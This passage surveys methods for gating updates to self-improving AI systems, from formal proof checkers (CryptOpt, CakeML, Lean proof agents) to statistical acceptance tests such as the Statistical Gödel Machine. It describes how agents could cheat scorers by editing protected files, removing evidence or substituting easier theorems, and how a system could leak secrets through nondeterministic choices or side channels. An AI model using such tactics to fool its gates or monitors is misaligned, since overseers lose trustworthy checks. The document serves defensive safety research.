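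The theorem does not imply the paper's corollary that no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe will be safe after its next update. The theorem covers all programs, including those whose safety is unknown, and knowing that a program is safe can make the question much easier. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update keeps the answer to input 0 but makes the program run forever on every other input. Every safe program then becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right every time.

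A weaker version of the corollary is true. Under some update rules, but not all, it is impossible to predict in general whether a safe system will stay safe. One such rule, with the same definition of safety, produces a new program that, on input *n*, checks the old program's answers to inputs 0 to *n*. The new program returns 0 if they were all 0, and otherwise runs forever. A safe program then stays safe exactly when all its answers are 0, and Pérez-Acle proves that no algorithm can decide this for every program that always answers.

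The claim that only unchanging systems can have lasting certificates is also too strong. Suppose a customer service agent sends every payment through a fixed program that blocks amounts over $100. If the agent cannot alter or bypass that program, the limit on each payment holds no matter how much the agent's behaviour changes.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that adding more supervisors cannot solve the problem. A supervisor weaker than the system would miss some violations, while one strong enough to catch them would be a general, self-modifying AI that also needs a supervisor. This is a serious objection to plans in which each AI system oversees the next. But a proof checker is neither general nor self-modifying, and it can be much simpler than the system because it only checks proofs that the system has to find.

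Another theorem in the paper does apply to many practical gates. If a verifier checks only finitely many behaviours and accepts whenever all of them are correct, there is a sequence of systems that all pass, even though each one misbehaves somewhere the verifier didn't check. Moser and colleagues' chain of updates illustrates a related weakness of bounded checks and shows how the true score can get worse with each accepted update.

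Compared with *The Self-Improvement Problem*, the June paper mainly adds the question of persistence. Its theorem gives a reason not to assume that a certificate for one version covers the next, but it adds no new limit on a gate that checks each new version before installing it. The paper also warns that if a new version starts work while the verifier is still running, it acts for a time without a certificate.

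## Evolutionary search checked by formal proof

An automatic gate cannot recognise every good change, but it only has to recognise the ones its search is likely to propose. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that formal verification could both guard such a search and serve as its fitness function, the measure that determines which candidates survive.

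His argument begins with natural selection, which can take an animal's whole lifetime to evaluate it and tests it only in the situations that happen to arise. Judging a mate by displays that are hard to produce gives an earlier result, but an animal with a good display can still have a serious flaw, as can software that passes its tests. A proof about a program covers every situation the program could meet, and a computer can check the proof before the program runs. Other people can recheck it with little effort, even if they distrust whoever found it. Search could therefore become both faster and safer, though debates about AI often assume a trade-off between speed and safety.

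The claim about speed needs qualifying, because somebody must first find the proof, which can take far longer than running a test. A proof checker also gives only a yes or a no, so it cannot rank two correct programs or show that a faulty candidate is getting closer to correct. CryptOpt, Chlipala's main working example, scores programs by their measured running time and uses formal verification to accept or reject them.

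### How CryptOpt works

Secure web connections depend on arithmetic with very large numbers, where results wrap around at a fixed prime number as hours do on a clock. Experts used to write the fastest code for this by hand in assembly language, which corresponds closely to a processor's instructions, and their mistakes sometimes created security flaws. Fiat Cryptography, an earlier project by Chlipala and others, generates such code automatically, with a computer-checked proof that it computes the right function. All major web browsers use some of its output. But the first versions produced code in languages such as C, and ordinary compilers (programs that translate code into a lower-level language) turned it into slower assembly than the experts' best.

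In 2023, Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, in *CryptOpt*, replaced the ordinary compiler with an evolutionary search:

1. Generate a random assembly version of the function that should be correct.
2. Mutate it, either by moving one operation to another place where its inputs are ready, or by swapping an instruction for another that does the same job.
3. Run the old and new versions many times on the actual processor, in random order, and compare their median times.
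4. Keep the new version unless it is slower, and return to step 2.
5. When the budget of 200,000 mutations runs out, send the fastest version to a checker, which compares it with the code that Fiat Cryptography proved correct.

The search applies 1,000 mutations to each of 20 random starting points, then another 180,000 to the best result. Because it times candidates on real hardware, it can exploit undocumented features of a chip.

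The checker runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers. Here is a simplified case:

```
original:   t = a + b,   result = t + c
variant:    t = c + a,   result = t + b
faulty:     t = c + a,   result = t + a
```

The checker expands each result into a list of terms and sorts it. The original and the variant both give *a*, *b*, *c*, so they agree on every input. The faulty program gives *a*, *a*, *c*, so the checker rejects it. If each input is a 64-bit number, there are 2^192 possible combinations, far too many to test, but comparing the lists covers them all. The real checker uses many more rules of this kind, and its designers proved in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) that it never accepts two programs that behave differently.

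No checker can determine whether two programs are equivalent for every possible pair. This one avoids most of the difficulty because its designers built it together with the search. The programs contain no loops or branches, and the mutations use only changes that the checker can recognise, so correct candidates should always pass. If the checker lacked a rule and rejected a correct program, the search would be slower but no less safe.

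An older optimiser, STOKE, makes less restricted changes to code. Kuepper and colleagues ran it for more than three days, but it never produced a correct program from scratch, and most of its attempts to improve existing code timed out or gave faulty results. CryptOpt is more restricted, so it can rearrange a calculation but cannot discover a new method of multiplication. Chlipala suggests letting a language model propose the variants. The guarantee would still hold, although a truly new method might need rules that the checker doesn't have.

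### Speed and remaining trust

Across ten processors and 18 functions, CryptOpt's code ran on average 1.74 times as fast as the output of the GCC compiler and 1.40 times as fast as Clang's. The gains varied widely, as these results for multiplication show. The first column lists standard cryptographic schemes.

| Multiplication for | Speed relative to GCC | Speed relative to Clang |
| --- | --- | --- |
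| secp256k1 (used by Bitcoin) | 2.62 | 1.80 |
| P-256 | 2.61 | 1.70 |
| Curve25519 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Curve448 | 0.98 | 1.19 |
| P-521 | 0.97 | 1.30 |

The last two functions are long, and Kuepper and colleagues suspect that a single mutation changes their running time too little to measure. The results were closer against hand-written assembly. Substituting CryptOpt's code into two versions of Curve25519 in OpenSSL made one about 1% faster and the other about 1% slower. For secp256k1, the verified version needed about 4% fewer processor cycles than the hand-written one. CryptOpt did best on the newest Intel chips, which human experts had not yet had time to optimise for.

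Checking took between 0.06 seconds and more than five minutes per function. Curve25519 multiplication averaged 0.29 seconds, so checking all 200,000 mutations would take about 16 hours. For the slowest function, it would take two years. CryptOpt avoids this by checking only the final program, which works because faulty intermediate versions are never used outside the search. A self-improving agent that uses each new version to make the next would need more frequent checks.

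The guarantee does not depend on the search or on any C compiler, so a bug in either could waste time but could not get a wrong program past the checker. It does depend on several other things:

- the mathematical description of the function must be the one that people want;
- the formal model of the processor's instructions must match real chips;
- Coq, and the tools that turn the checker into a program people can run, must work correctly;
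- the surrounding software must meet the theorem's conditions, such as supplying valid memory addresses.

This gate does well in three of the four senses of "unhackable": it is sound, it reads nothing except the code, and the search cannot edit it. The weakness is in its specification, which is exact about results but doesn't cover everything that matters. The theorem covers outputs, registers and memory, but not running time, and an attacker who can time cryptographic code may be able to work out a secret key. Kuepper and colleagues argue separately that their mutations preserve the original code's protection against this, because the mutations never add a branch or a memory address that depends on a secret.

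### A compiler that improves itself

CryptOpt improves cryptographic code but not itself. Chlipala proposes a verified compiler that compiles itself as a safe test of self-improvement. Developers have used compilers to build better compilers for decades, and compiler correctness has an exact definition: the translated program must behave as the original did.

Let S be the compiler's source code, and suppose that somebody has proved that a compiler following S preserves the behaviour of every program. Let C(1) be a runnable version that provably behaves as S specifies. Each later version comes from running the current one on S:

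```
C(n+1)  =  the output of C(n) when its input is S
```

If C(n) behaves as S specifies, it preserves the behaviour of every program it compiles. S is one of those programs, so C(n+1) also behaves as S specifies. C(1) is correct by assumption, so by induction the compiler stays correct for any number of rounds, without a new proof in any round.

The argument guarantees correctness but not progress. A compiler that always gives the same output for the same input stops changing at C(2), because C(1) and C(2) compute the same function and C(3) is therefore identical to C(2). Improvement could continue if the compiler searched for fast programs under a time limit, because a faster compiler could search further in the same time. The induction covers this case as long as every program the search may return is correct. A change to S itself, such as a new kind of optimisation, needs a new proof.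 Chlipala's challenge is accordingly to build a self-compiling compiler that runs large searches on many processors in parallel. He considers both large-scale search and parallelism mostly absent from existing verified compilers.

CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, comes closest. Myreen (2021) describes the project's goal as end-to-end verified code. Sewell, Myreen and colleagues (2023) report in *Cakes That Bake Cakes* that the compiler can translate its own implementation, with a proof that the translation is correct. CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, cannot do this because it compiles C but is written in another language.

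CakeML's developers produce C(1) by running the compiler on its own source inside the theorem prover HOL. This produces machine code and a theorem that the code implements the compiler. According to the CakeML build instructions, the process takes several hours and may need at least 64 gigabytes of memory. The small part that handles input and output still needs an ordinary C compiler.

It may seem excessive to prove something about the machine code when the source already has a proof. Ken Thompson explained the danger in "Reflections on Trusting Trust", his 1984 lecture on accepting the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. An attacker can plant a backdoor that appears in no source code:

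1. Change the compiler's source so that, when it compiles a certain program, such as the one that checks passwords, it adds a backdoor.
2. Add a second change so that, when it compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. Compile this source and install the resulting compiler everywhere.
4. Restore the original source.

Anyone who now compiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets another compromised compiler. Even if the source has a correct proof, the induction fails at its first step because C(1) does not behave as S specifies. Self-improving AI has a similar problem when a trait passes from one model to the next through training data that shows no trace of it, so inspecting the inputs to an update is not enough in either case.

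Producing C(1) inside HOL removes the need to trust an earlier CakeML compiler, but HOL itself runs on compiled software that must still be trusted. A hidden change in that software would have to make HOL accept a false theorem about CakeML, which is harder to arrange than Thompson's backdoor but not impossible.

### What a correct program can still leak

The induction preserves only what the theorem covers, and Chlipala gives two warnings about what a theorem might omit. One concerns nondeterminism, where a specification allows several results for the same input. For example, a specification might require an email server to list a user's messages but allow any order. A malicious server could use the order to reveal another user's secrets while still meeting its specification. Ten messages can appear in 3,628,800 orders, more than enough to encode a six-digit security code.

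A compiler has much more freedom than this, because many machine-code programs do the same job. Its specification has to leave the choice among them open, or the compiler could never find a better optimisation. But if one compiler serves many customers, it could encode one customer's confidential source code in the choices it makes for another, even if nobody planned this. Chlipala argues that when designers leave a choice open, they should consider what would happen if an adversary made it.

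His other warning is about side channels, which reveal information through something other than the official output. Even if the email server always sorts messages by date, it may take longer to answer when the boss's inbox is full. Making every response take the same total time may not be enough, because a spy whose program runs on the same machine may be able to observe when the server writes to memory. The Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors showed that attacks of this general kind are practical.

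The standard remedy is to prove noninterference, which means that if two situations differ only in their secrets, everything an outsider can observe is the same in both. The proof covers only the observations the designers list. If they list outputs and total time but leave out memory activity, the spy can still use memory activity to learn the secrets.

Complete determinism would remove the compiler's freedom to improve, so Chlipala proposes a compromise. Designers define a menu of deterministic behaviours, each of which they have shown to be safe, and the system picks one and keeps to it. For the email server, the menu might allow sorting by date, sender or size. If a secret influenced the choice among these three, the choice could reveal less than two bits, and only once. Allowing any order of ten messages could reveal nearly 22 bits per request. If the choice depends only on public information,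 it reveals nothing about the secret. In related work on compilers, Chlipala and colleagues proved that each run settles on a single behaviour that secrets cannot influence.

Self-improvement complicates this remedy because each new version may choose again. A server that did so after every update could leak a little of a secret each time, so the gate would have to verify that no secret influences any of the choices. The menu itself also has to be right. Chlipala imagines one whose options all respect human rights but design factories in different ways, and he doesn't explain how anyone would prove that the options respect those rights. He presents the menu as the closest thing he has to a general principle for alignment, not as a solution.

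### Proof agents that rewrite themselves

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that evolves agents instead of cryptographic code. The agents rewrite their own methods for proving mathematical theorems, and the proof checker Lean verifies their proofs. The design builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, Hyperagents.

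A fixed program, the trusted runtime, checks proofs, computes scores and manages the set of test problems. The language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, also stays the same. Everything else about the agent may evolve: its prompts, its tools, the steps it follows to find a proof, and the code that proposes further changes. The first agent was deliberately simple, making one attempt at each proof and checking it once.

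Agents that can edit code next to the scorer have obvious ways to cheat, and the runtime blocks several of them. It ignores an agent's report of success and rechecks the returned proof together with the original theorem statement. It rejects proofs that use Lean's placeholders for missing steps or contain new top-level commands, which an agent could use to substitute an easier theorem. The agent's code runs in a separate process on a copy of its files, and the runtime reverts or rejects any change to the protected files. Removing evidence, which defeated the scorer in the Darwin Gödel Machine, would not help an agent here because the evidence is the proof itself.

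The test problems also change. The search uses 76 at a time, ranging from single-step exercises to problems from the Putnam competition for university students. If the best agent solves more than 30%, the runtime may replace up to six problems that every agent in that generation solved. The replacements are harder once the best agent has solved at least 70% of the problems at the current level.

To compare scores across problem sets, the runtime tests the best agent again on the new set. If its score falls from 40% to 32%, the runtime multiplies later scores by 40/32, or 1.25. This multiplier reached 3.17 by the end of the run. It may overstate how much harder the problems became, because the best agent in any round was probably a little lucky and would tend to score lower on a second test even if the problems were no harder.

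Li and colleagues therefore also tested the agents on 244 problems that played no part in selection. After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1% of them, compared with 12.7% for the first agent. In a run where the 76 problems never changed, the best agent solved 32.0%. Progress was uneven, with one agent from the second generation already solving 38.9% and one from the ninth solving only 11.9%.

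The comparison between changing and fixed problems is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues tested nine agents from the first run and only two from the second, so the first had more chances to produce a high score. They also ran each version only once. The choice of 244 problems alone probably doesn't explain the 13-point gap, but repeating both runs might have given a quite different gap.

Most of the successful changes were modest. Agents learned to write a complete proof, read Lean's error messages and try again, and they built tools to check that the theorems they cited existed. Several tried to divide proofs into smaller lemmas, but they often failed to combine them, and only finished proofs counted toward the score. One agent's method needed to start extra processes, which the runtime forbids, and a simplified descendant performed badly. Goedel-Architect, a system with a human-designed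 workflow, solves 99.2% of the same kind of problem, though with a different language model.

These results support the claim that a sound verifier can guide open-ended changes to an agent's code. However, Lean verifies only the theorems, not whether a rewritten agent respects its permissions or would behave well on another task. Such an agent could lose a safety property the same way the agents in earlier experiments did, and its score would not reveal the loss.

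### Exchanging updates without trust

A self-improving system might also adopt improvements that other systems have found, much as bacteria pass genes directly to one another. But a system that installs code from an unfamiliar source may import a flaw that its own search would never have produced.

Digital signatures confirm who sent the code, but not that it is safe. Chlipala's *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* gives the example of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package. A new maintainer took it over and added malicious code that became active only in particular circumstances involving bitcoin. The code came from the package's maintainer, so verifying its origin would not have helped. Honest developers can also distribute dangerous bugs by accident.

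Proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in his doctoral thesis in the 1990s, addresses both problems. The recipient decides what property the code must have. The sender, who knows the code best, supplies a proof that it does. The recipient checks the proof and installs the code only if the proof is valid, so it does not need to trust the sender or repeat the sender's work. In a dual-loop design, outside updates would have to pass the same check as the system's own.

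The protection depends on which property the recipient asks for. Chlipala distinguishes three kinds:

- functional correctness, which states exactly what the code must compute and usually takes the most work to prove;
- isolation, which requires that the code not interfere with other parts of the system, for example by reading memory it has no right to;
- side-channel security, which requires that timing and similar effects reveal no secrets.

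A planning tool could satisfy an isolation requirement and still give bad advice. But isolation is attractive because languages such as Rust can check much of it automatically. Early work on proof-carrying code concentrated on memory safety for the same reason.

People usually write and verify programs in a readable language, but computers run the compiled version, so the proof has to cover that version too. A certified compiler, such as CompCert, has a proof that it always translates correctly. A certifying compiler produces a new proof with each translation, and the recipient checks that proof instead of trusting the compiler. Chlipala compares the first kind to a builder with excellent credentials and the second to a builder who supplies documents showing that each house is sound.

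The alternative to requiring a proof is to run unfamiliar code in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can reach. A sandbox slows the code down and generally cannot prevent leaks through side channels. When it detects a violation, it can often only stop the program, which could be dangerous if the program controls something important. A proof avoids these problems, when one can be found. Chlipala imagines a market in which competing agents sell one another verified improvements, but warns that choosing the right specification would still be hard.

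### Whether the important goals can be specified

The main objection to extending this approach to alignment is that human goals, neural networks and the physical world lack the exact definitions of success that arithmetic, compilers and theorems have.

In the most ambitious proposal, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), powerful AI would run only on hardware that refuses any program without a proof of safety. AI could write the program and the proof, but not the proof checker, which can be very small. One existing checker is 300 lines of Python. People would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them find omissions. Drones and machines that synthesise DNA would also need their own proofs to operate.

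Tegmark and Omohundro accept that neural networks are probably too messy to verify, and they expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. Instead, a network would learn a task, and an AI would then extract what the network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. They argue that networks are valuable because they learn well, and that ordinary code could run just as efficiently once the learning is over. They admit that an AI able to explain all its own knowledge in code might have to be as intelligent as a human, in which case the method could arrive too late.

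They argue that only proof is sufficient to establish safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property of a fully described computer with finite memory has no proof, somebody could violate it. This is true in principle, but the shortest proof may be far too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one does not show that a weakness exists. The theorem also does not help with a physical system that nobody has fully described.

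Andrew Dickson's detailed 2024 critique centres on this gap between description and reality. Engineers used formal verification on electronics that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. The proof excluded certain design errors, but it did not cover the parachute, the weather or a failed transistor. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions. Self-driving cars also benefit from formal methods, but none comes with a proof that it will not crash.

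Proofs about biology are harder still. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body, perhaps over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, which was about the limit of what was possible. A perfect model would also need data about its starting point. Google's map of one cubic millimetre of brain, a millionth of the brain's volume, took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson adds that even a valid proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine in front of you is the one the proof describes. This problem is smaller for a company that installs its own updates, since it can check that it is running the file it verified.

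Omohundro replied that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He pointed out that physicists have precise laws for everyday conditions and that engineering fields have tested models and design rules. Critics answered that engineers rarely derive those models from the basic laws and often rely on measurements, so the chain of proof has gaps.

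Another participant in the exchange argued that one can prove a program resists attack, but that even inside computers it is much harder to prove the program never harms anything else. A series of harmless-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database on the other side of the world. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might affect.

Asked whether he hoped to prove that a brain-like AI would always act safely, Omohundro said his focus was on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. That goal is narrower than the 2023 paper's, which included guarantees that an AI never lies or invents biological weapons. It is also much more plausible, because experts can write specifications for secure software, encryption and access controls, which make up a trusted core.

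Omohundro also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at a doctoral level by 2026. AI has since far exceeded that level, so the forecast looks cautious. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help find proofs, and argued that modelling and specification were the larger problem. Progress in theorem proving has since made that problem more prominent.

Changes to the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the British government's research agency, reflect both points. ARIA began the programme in 2024, hoping to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper". In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely. Because AI has advanced faster than expected, the programme has also moved £18 million from training specialised models to building verification tools.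 Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where earlier verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, survived sustained attacks by expert testers.

As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and research on how groups with different preferences can agree on acceptable risks. The programme does not assume that the AI helping with this work is trustworthy, but Ammann acknowledges that how much the AI can help depends on how well aligned it is.

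For neural networks, the programme is studying certificates that are hard to find but easier to check, such as Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state of a system, and that number falls at each step until the system reaches its target. For example, if a controller at least halves a machine's distance from its target every second, the square of that distance is a Lyapunov function, because it falls to a quarter or less each second. Verifying this decrease for all states shows that the machine approaches its target from any starting point, so there is no need to follow each path separately. An AI can search for the function by training another network, and a small trusted program can check the result. This works for targets that engineers can measure, such as a stable voltage, but nobody has a comparable function for honesty.

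Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar distinction in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He favours using AI to build verified software but says this is no substitute for work on AI safety. He also doubts that verified tools used in place of generally capable AI could compete with it.

Engineers can still use proofs to limit what an unverified network does. One design that Ammann describes combines a main controller, a monitor and a simple backup controller. For example, a neural network might control a water tank 100 centimetres deep. The water can rise by at most 2 centimetres per second, the monitor measures it every second, and the backup needs 3 seconds to close the inlet. If the monitor hands control to the backup whenever it measures 92 centimetres or more, the tank can't overflow, because the water can rise by at most 2 centimetres before the next measurement and another 6 while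 the inlet closes.

This proof does not depend on the neural network, so an improvement loop could change the network any number of times without weakening the guarantee. It assumes that the sensor works, the inlet closes in time and no other pipe feeds the tank. The network could still waste water or misreport its work, because the specification covers only the water level.

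## Checking updates with tests and statistics

Designers can test whether a new prompt, a new memory or a round of retraining makes an agent better, but they can't prove it. A gate that relies on tests will therefore sometimes accept a worse version or reject a better one.

Suppose that 20% of proposed updates are harmful, and that the gate passes 5% of those and 90% of the rest. Of 1,000 proposals, it accepts 10 harmful updates and 720 others:

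```
harmful share of accepted updates  =  10 / 730        =  1.4%
chance of none among 50 accepted   =  (720 / 730)^50  =  50%
```

The chance that none of 200 accepted updates is harmful is 6%. To have a 95% chance of accepting no harmful update among 50, the gate would have to pass only about 0.4% of harmful proposals instead of 5%. If half of all proposals were harmful and the gate still passed 5% of those, the chance of accepting no harmful update among 50 would be only 7%. The share of proposals that are harmful and the share of those that the gate passes can both rise over time, because the improvement loop builds on whatever the gate accepts.

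### Reusing the same test

If 100 candidates can each solve 70% of tasks and all take a 100-task test, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, and the best will typically score around 81%. A gate that picks the top score would record a gain of 11 points when nothing had improved. On new tasks, the winner would score about 70%. *Third Eye* (2026), a study of recursive self-improvement, avoids this error by selecting candidates on one set of items and scoring them on another.

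A loop can also overfit a test even if the model never sees the questions. In the self-training experiments of *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), the model never saw the exam, but the researchers chose each new design after looking at how the previous ones had scored on it. The paper acknowledges that this can overfit the exam and also reports results on a fresh one.

Some self-improving agents barely test their changes. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, models kept or dropped changes to their own prompts based on a single test conversation. A blind judge compared 20 of GPT-4o's changed versions with their predecessors and could not tell them apart. It rated GPT-5.1's changed versions worse than the originals more often than it rated them better.

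In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), the system's best candidate must beat the current version on tasks that no earlier round has used. Fresh tasks stop the loop from adapting to the test, but a candidate can still pass by luck. If each of 50 worthless candidates independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 92%.

### Anytime-valid tests and error budgets

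Testing costs money, so designers would like to stop as soon as the result is clear. But an ordinary statistical test keeps its 5% error rate only if they choose the sample size in advance and check the result once. If they check after each of ten equal batches and accept the update the first time it passes, the error rate rises to about 17%. An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate no matter how often they check.

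One such test works as a bet on the candidate. The gate starts with one unit of imaginary money. In each round, it runs the candidate and the current version on the same randomly chosen task and stakes 20% of its money on the candidate. A task that only the candidate solves multiplies the money by 1.2, one that only the current version solves multiplies it by 0.8, and a tie leaves it unchanged.

If the candidate is no better than the current version, these bets are fair at best, so the money does not grow on average. The chance that it *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α, by Ville's inequality. A gate that accepts when the money reaches 20 therefore wrongly accepts such a candidate at most 5% of the time. After 90 wins and 60 losses, the money is 1.2^90 × 0.8^60 = 20.5, so the gate accepts. After 75 of each, the money is less than 0.05.

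This controls the error for one candidate. To control it over the life of the system, designers set an error budget δ, the acceptable chance of making even one mistake, and divide it among the attempts. One schedule gives attempt *k* the share δ/(*k*(*k*+1)). With δ at 5%:

| Attempt | Allowed chance of error | Money needed to accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 |
| 3 | 0.42% | 240 |
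| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 |

The attempts' shares of the error budget never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts there are, so the chance of at least one mistake is at most 5%. Failed attempts also use up the budget, so a loop that submits many weak candidates makes it harder for a later good one to pass.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses these tools to replace the proof that the original Gödel machine required. (Schmidhuber had already acknowledged in *Goedel Machines* that on error-prone hardware even a theorem is only probably true.) The gate first freezes the candidate, the current version and the scoring rule, then reserves the attempt's share of the error budget. It runs fresh paired tests and installs the candidate only if the evidence reaches the required level.

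Let U(s) be the expected score of version *s*. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change raises U. It holds even if the proposer adapts to all earlier results. It needs four conditions:

- each test must be valid given everything that happened before it, which fresh random sampling ensures;
- the score and the source of test tasks must stay the same throughout;
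- the version installed must be exactly the version tested;
- the evaluator, the test data and the record of the budget must belong to the trusted core.

Restarting the software must not reset the count of attempts. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for any change to the evaluator, so their system cannot rewrite the check that its updates must pass.

In the first experiment, a program adjusted its method for calculating 36 integrals. The true effect of every change could be computed, so the gate's mistakes could be counted exactly. Each policy was tested in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds.

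| Policy | Runs with a mistaken acceptance | Final success rate | Paired tests per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept after a short screening test | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirm each candidate at a 5% error rate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Confirmation clearly helped, but it took about nine times as much computation as screening, and the error budget did no better than a simple 5% test. When the integrals had to be more accurate, screening alone made no mistakes either.

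In a second set of simulations, with random gains and losses, the budget cut the share of runs with a mistake from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect, and both policies very rarely accepted harmful changes. But when the larger improvements were worth 0.10, the budgeted gate accepted only 0.3 useful changes per run, compared with 1.3 for the simple test. By the tenth attempt, the budgeted gate had less than a 5% chance of detecting such an improvement. Wu and colleagues calculate that no test with the same error limit and 512 observations could have had more than a 15% chance.

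They also tried the gate on a real image classifier. The first candidate, trained further at a lower learning rate, raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images, and the gate installed it. Training from the new version produced a second candidate that appeared 0.4 points more accurate during development. In confirmation, the candidate alone was right 401 times and its parent alone 405 times, so the gate rejected it. Confirmation took about half a minute per candidate, while training took four hours in total. The run shows that the procedure works in practice, but two decisions are too few to estimate how often it errs.

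In the paper's 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues re-examined their 2025 results on image recognition and a simulated lunar lander, and found that the error bounds in their graphs did not justify accepting the updates shown. They no longer count these updates as certified improvements, which removes some of the support for the paper's earlier claims.

A loop of this kind may also stop accepting changes. Suppose each attempt can use at most 32 tests and the gate stakes 20% on each test. A candidate that wins every test ends with 1.2^32, or about 342. The fourth attempt requires 400, so no candidate could pass from then on, however good it was. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from one attempt can be, and the error shares have a finite sum, the gate will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes. Allowing more tests per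 attempt over time can avoid this. Resetting the budget also lets changes through again, but it gives up the lifetime guarantee.

### Gates for agents that change their own data

Assuming a fixed source of test tasks is a strong assumption when an agent's updates affect its later actions and therefore the data it collects. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine and tries to account for this effect. The language model stays frozen, and the agent may change only the program around it, including its prompts, tools and step limits, and a small component that chooses among written strategies.

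To judge an edit to that program, the gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates:

```
bound  =  lower limit on the average gain  -  ε × shift in rewards

accept if bound ≥ -tolerance
```

The lower limit is anytime-valid and uses that attempt's share of an error budget. The shift is the distance between the two versions' reward distributions, and ε reflects how strongly changing the agent alters the situations it later meets. If the lower limit is 0.04, the shift is 0.10 and ε is 0.2, then the bound is 0.02 and the edit passes.

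A tolerance above zero lets the gate accept edits that make the agent slightly worse, and these small losses can add up over many updates. Medical regulators face the same problem, called bio-creep, when they approve each new version of a product for being nearly as good as the last. Wu and colleagues say a 2021 study of medical software updates analysed bio-creep. Their own rule requires strict improvement, which avoids the problem for the measured score.

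Sengupta calls the guarantee for the whole system a conjecture. Each statistical tool has a published proof, but nobody has proved that the combination stays safe when the agent writes its own proposals and each edit changes the data. The correction also relies on a value of ε that designers must choose and cannot reliably estimate while the agent runs. One natural-looking schedule exceeds the budget by 69%, which would quietly void the guarantee.

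The published results provide little evidence about the gate. On 52 software bugs, the full set of methods raised the number GPT-5.5 solved from 29 to 34, and the number GLM 5.2 solved from 24 to 28. But the gate for program edits was switched off in these runs, because it took about 90 minutes per round and everything else took about seven. In a separate run with only that gate switched on, it accepted no edits, and the unchanged agent solved 36 bugs. Two runs of effectively the same agent therefore differed by seven bugs, more than the gain of five that Sengupta attributes to the methods.

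A smaller example from the same system is a better argument for testing changes. The agent's code edits often failed to apply, apparently because it copied extra markers from the bug reports. The system tested the obvious repair, stripping the markers, on 34 recorded failures. The repair fixed none of them, so the system did not adopt it.

### Updates that damage later learning

An update can raise an agent's current score while leaving it less able to learn later. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025; originally titled "Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents") calls this the utility-learning tension. An agent chooses changes because they improve some measure on limited data, but reliable learning depends on the range of models the agent could end up with.

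Their example is an agent that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. It may add a term whenever this improves its score. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit ten points perfectly however they are labelled, even at random. So although each added term improved the score, a perfect score on ten examples doesn't indicate how well the agent will classify the next point.

The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree *d* on a line, it is *d* + 1. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that an agent keeps a guarantee of reliable learning, whatever the source of the data, exactly when there is a fixed limit on the VC dimension of all the models it could reach through its own changes, taken together. An agent that holds one fixed rule at a time has no flexibility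 at any given moment, but if it can swap that rule for any other, the VC dimension of the rules it can reach has no limit.

Their remedy requires each change to pass two gates. The change must reduce the error on separate validation data by more than a margin τ, and it must keep the agent within a family of models whose capacity is at most K(*m*), a cap that depends on the number of training examples *m*. The margin allows for measurement error. For example, if every validation estimate is accurate to within one percentage point, a measured improvement of more than two points must be real. The cap makes such accuracy possible across all the models the agent might choose.

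*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) explains that alignment depends on the agent generalising from safety training and human feedback. If designers correct 50 harmful answers, an agent with too much flexibility could change only those 50 and otherwise behave as before.

The theorem describes the worst case, so exceeding the cap removes the guarantee without making failure certain. Large neural networks can memorise random labels, yet often generalise well from real data. Capacity is hard to calculate for an agent that combines a language model with tools and memory. The proof also assumes that training and validation examples are drawn independently from one unchanging source, and an agent that generates its own training data breaks that assumption.

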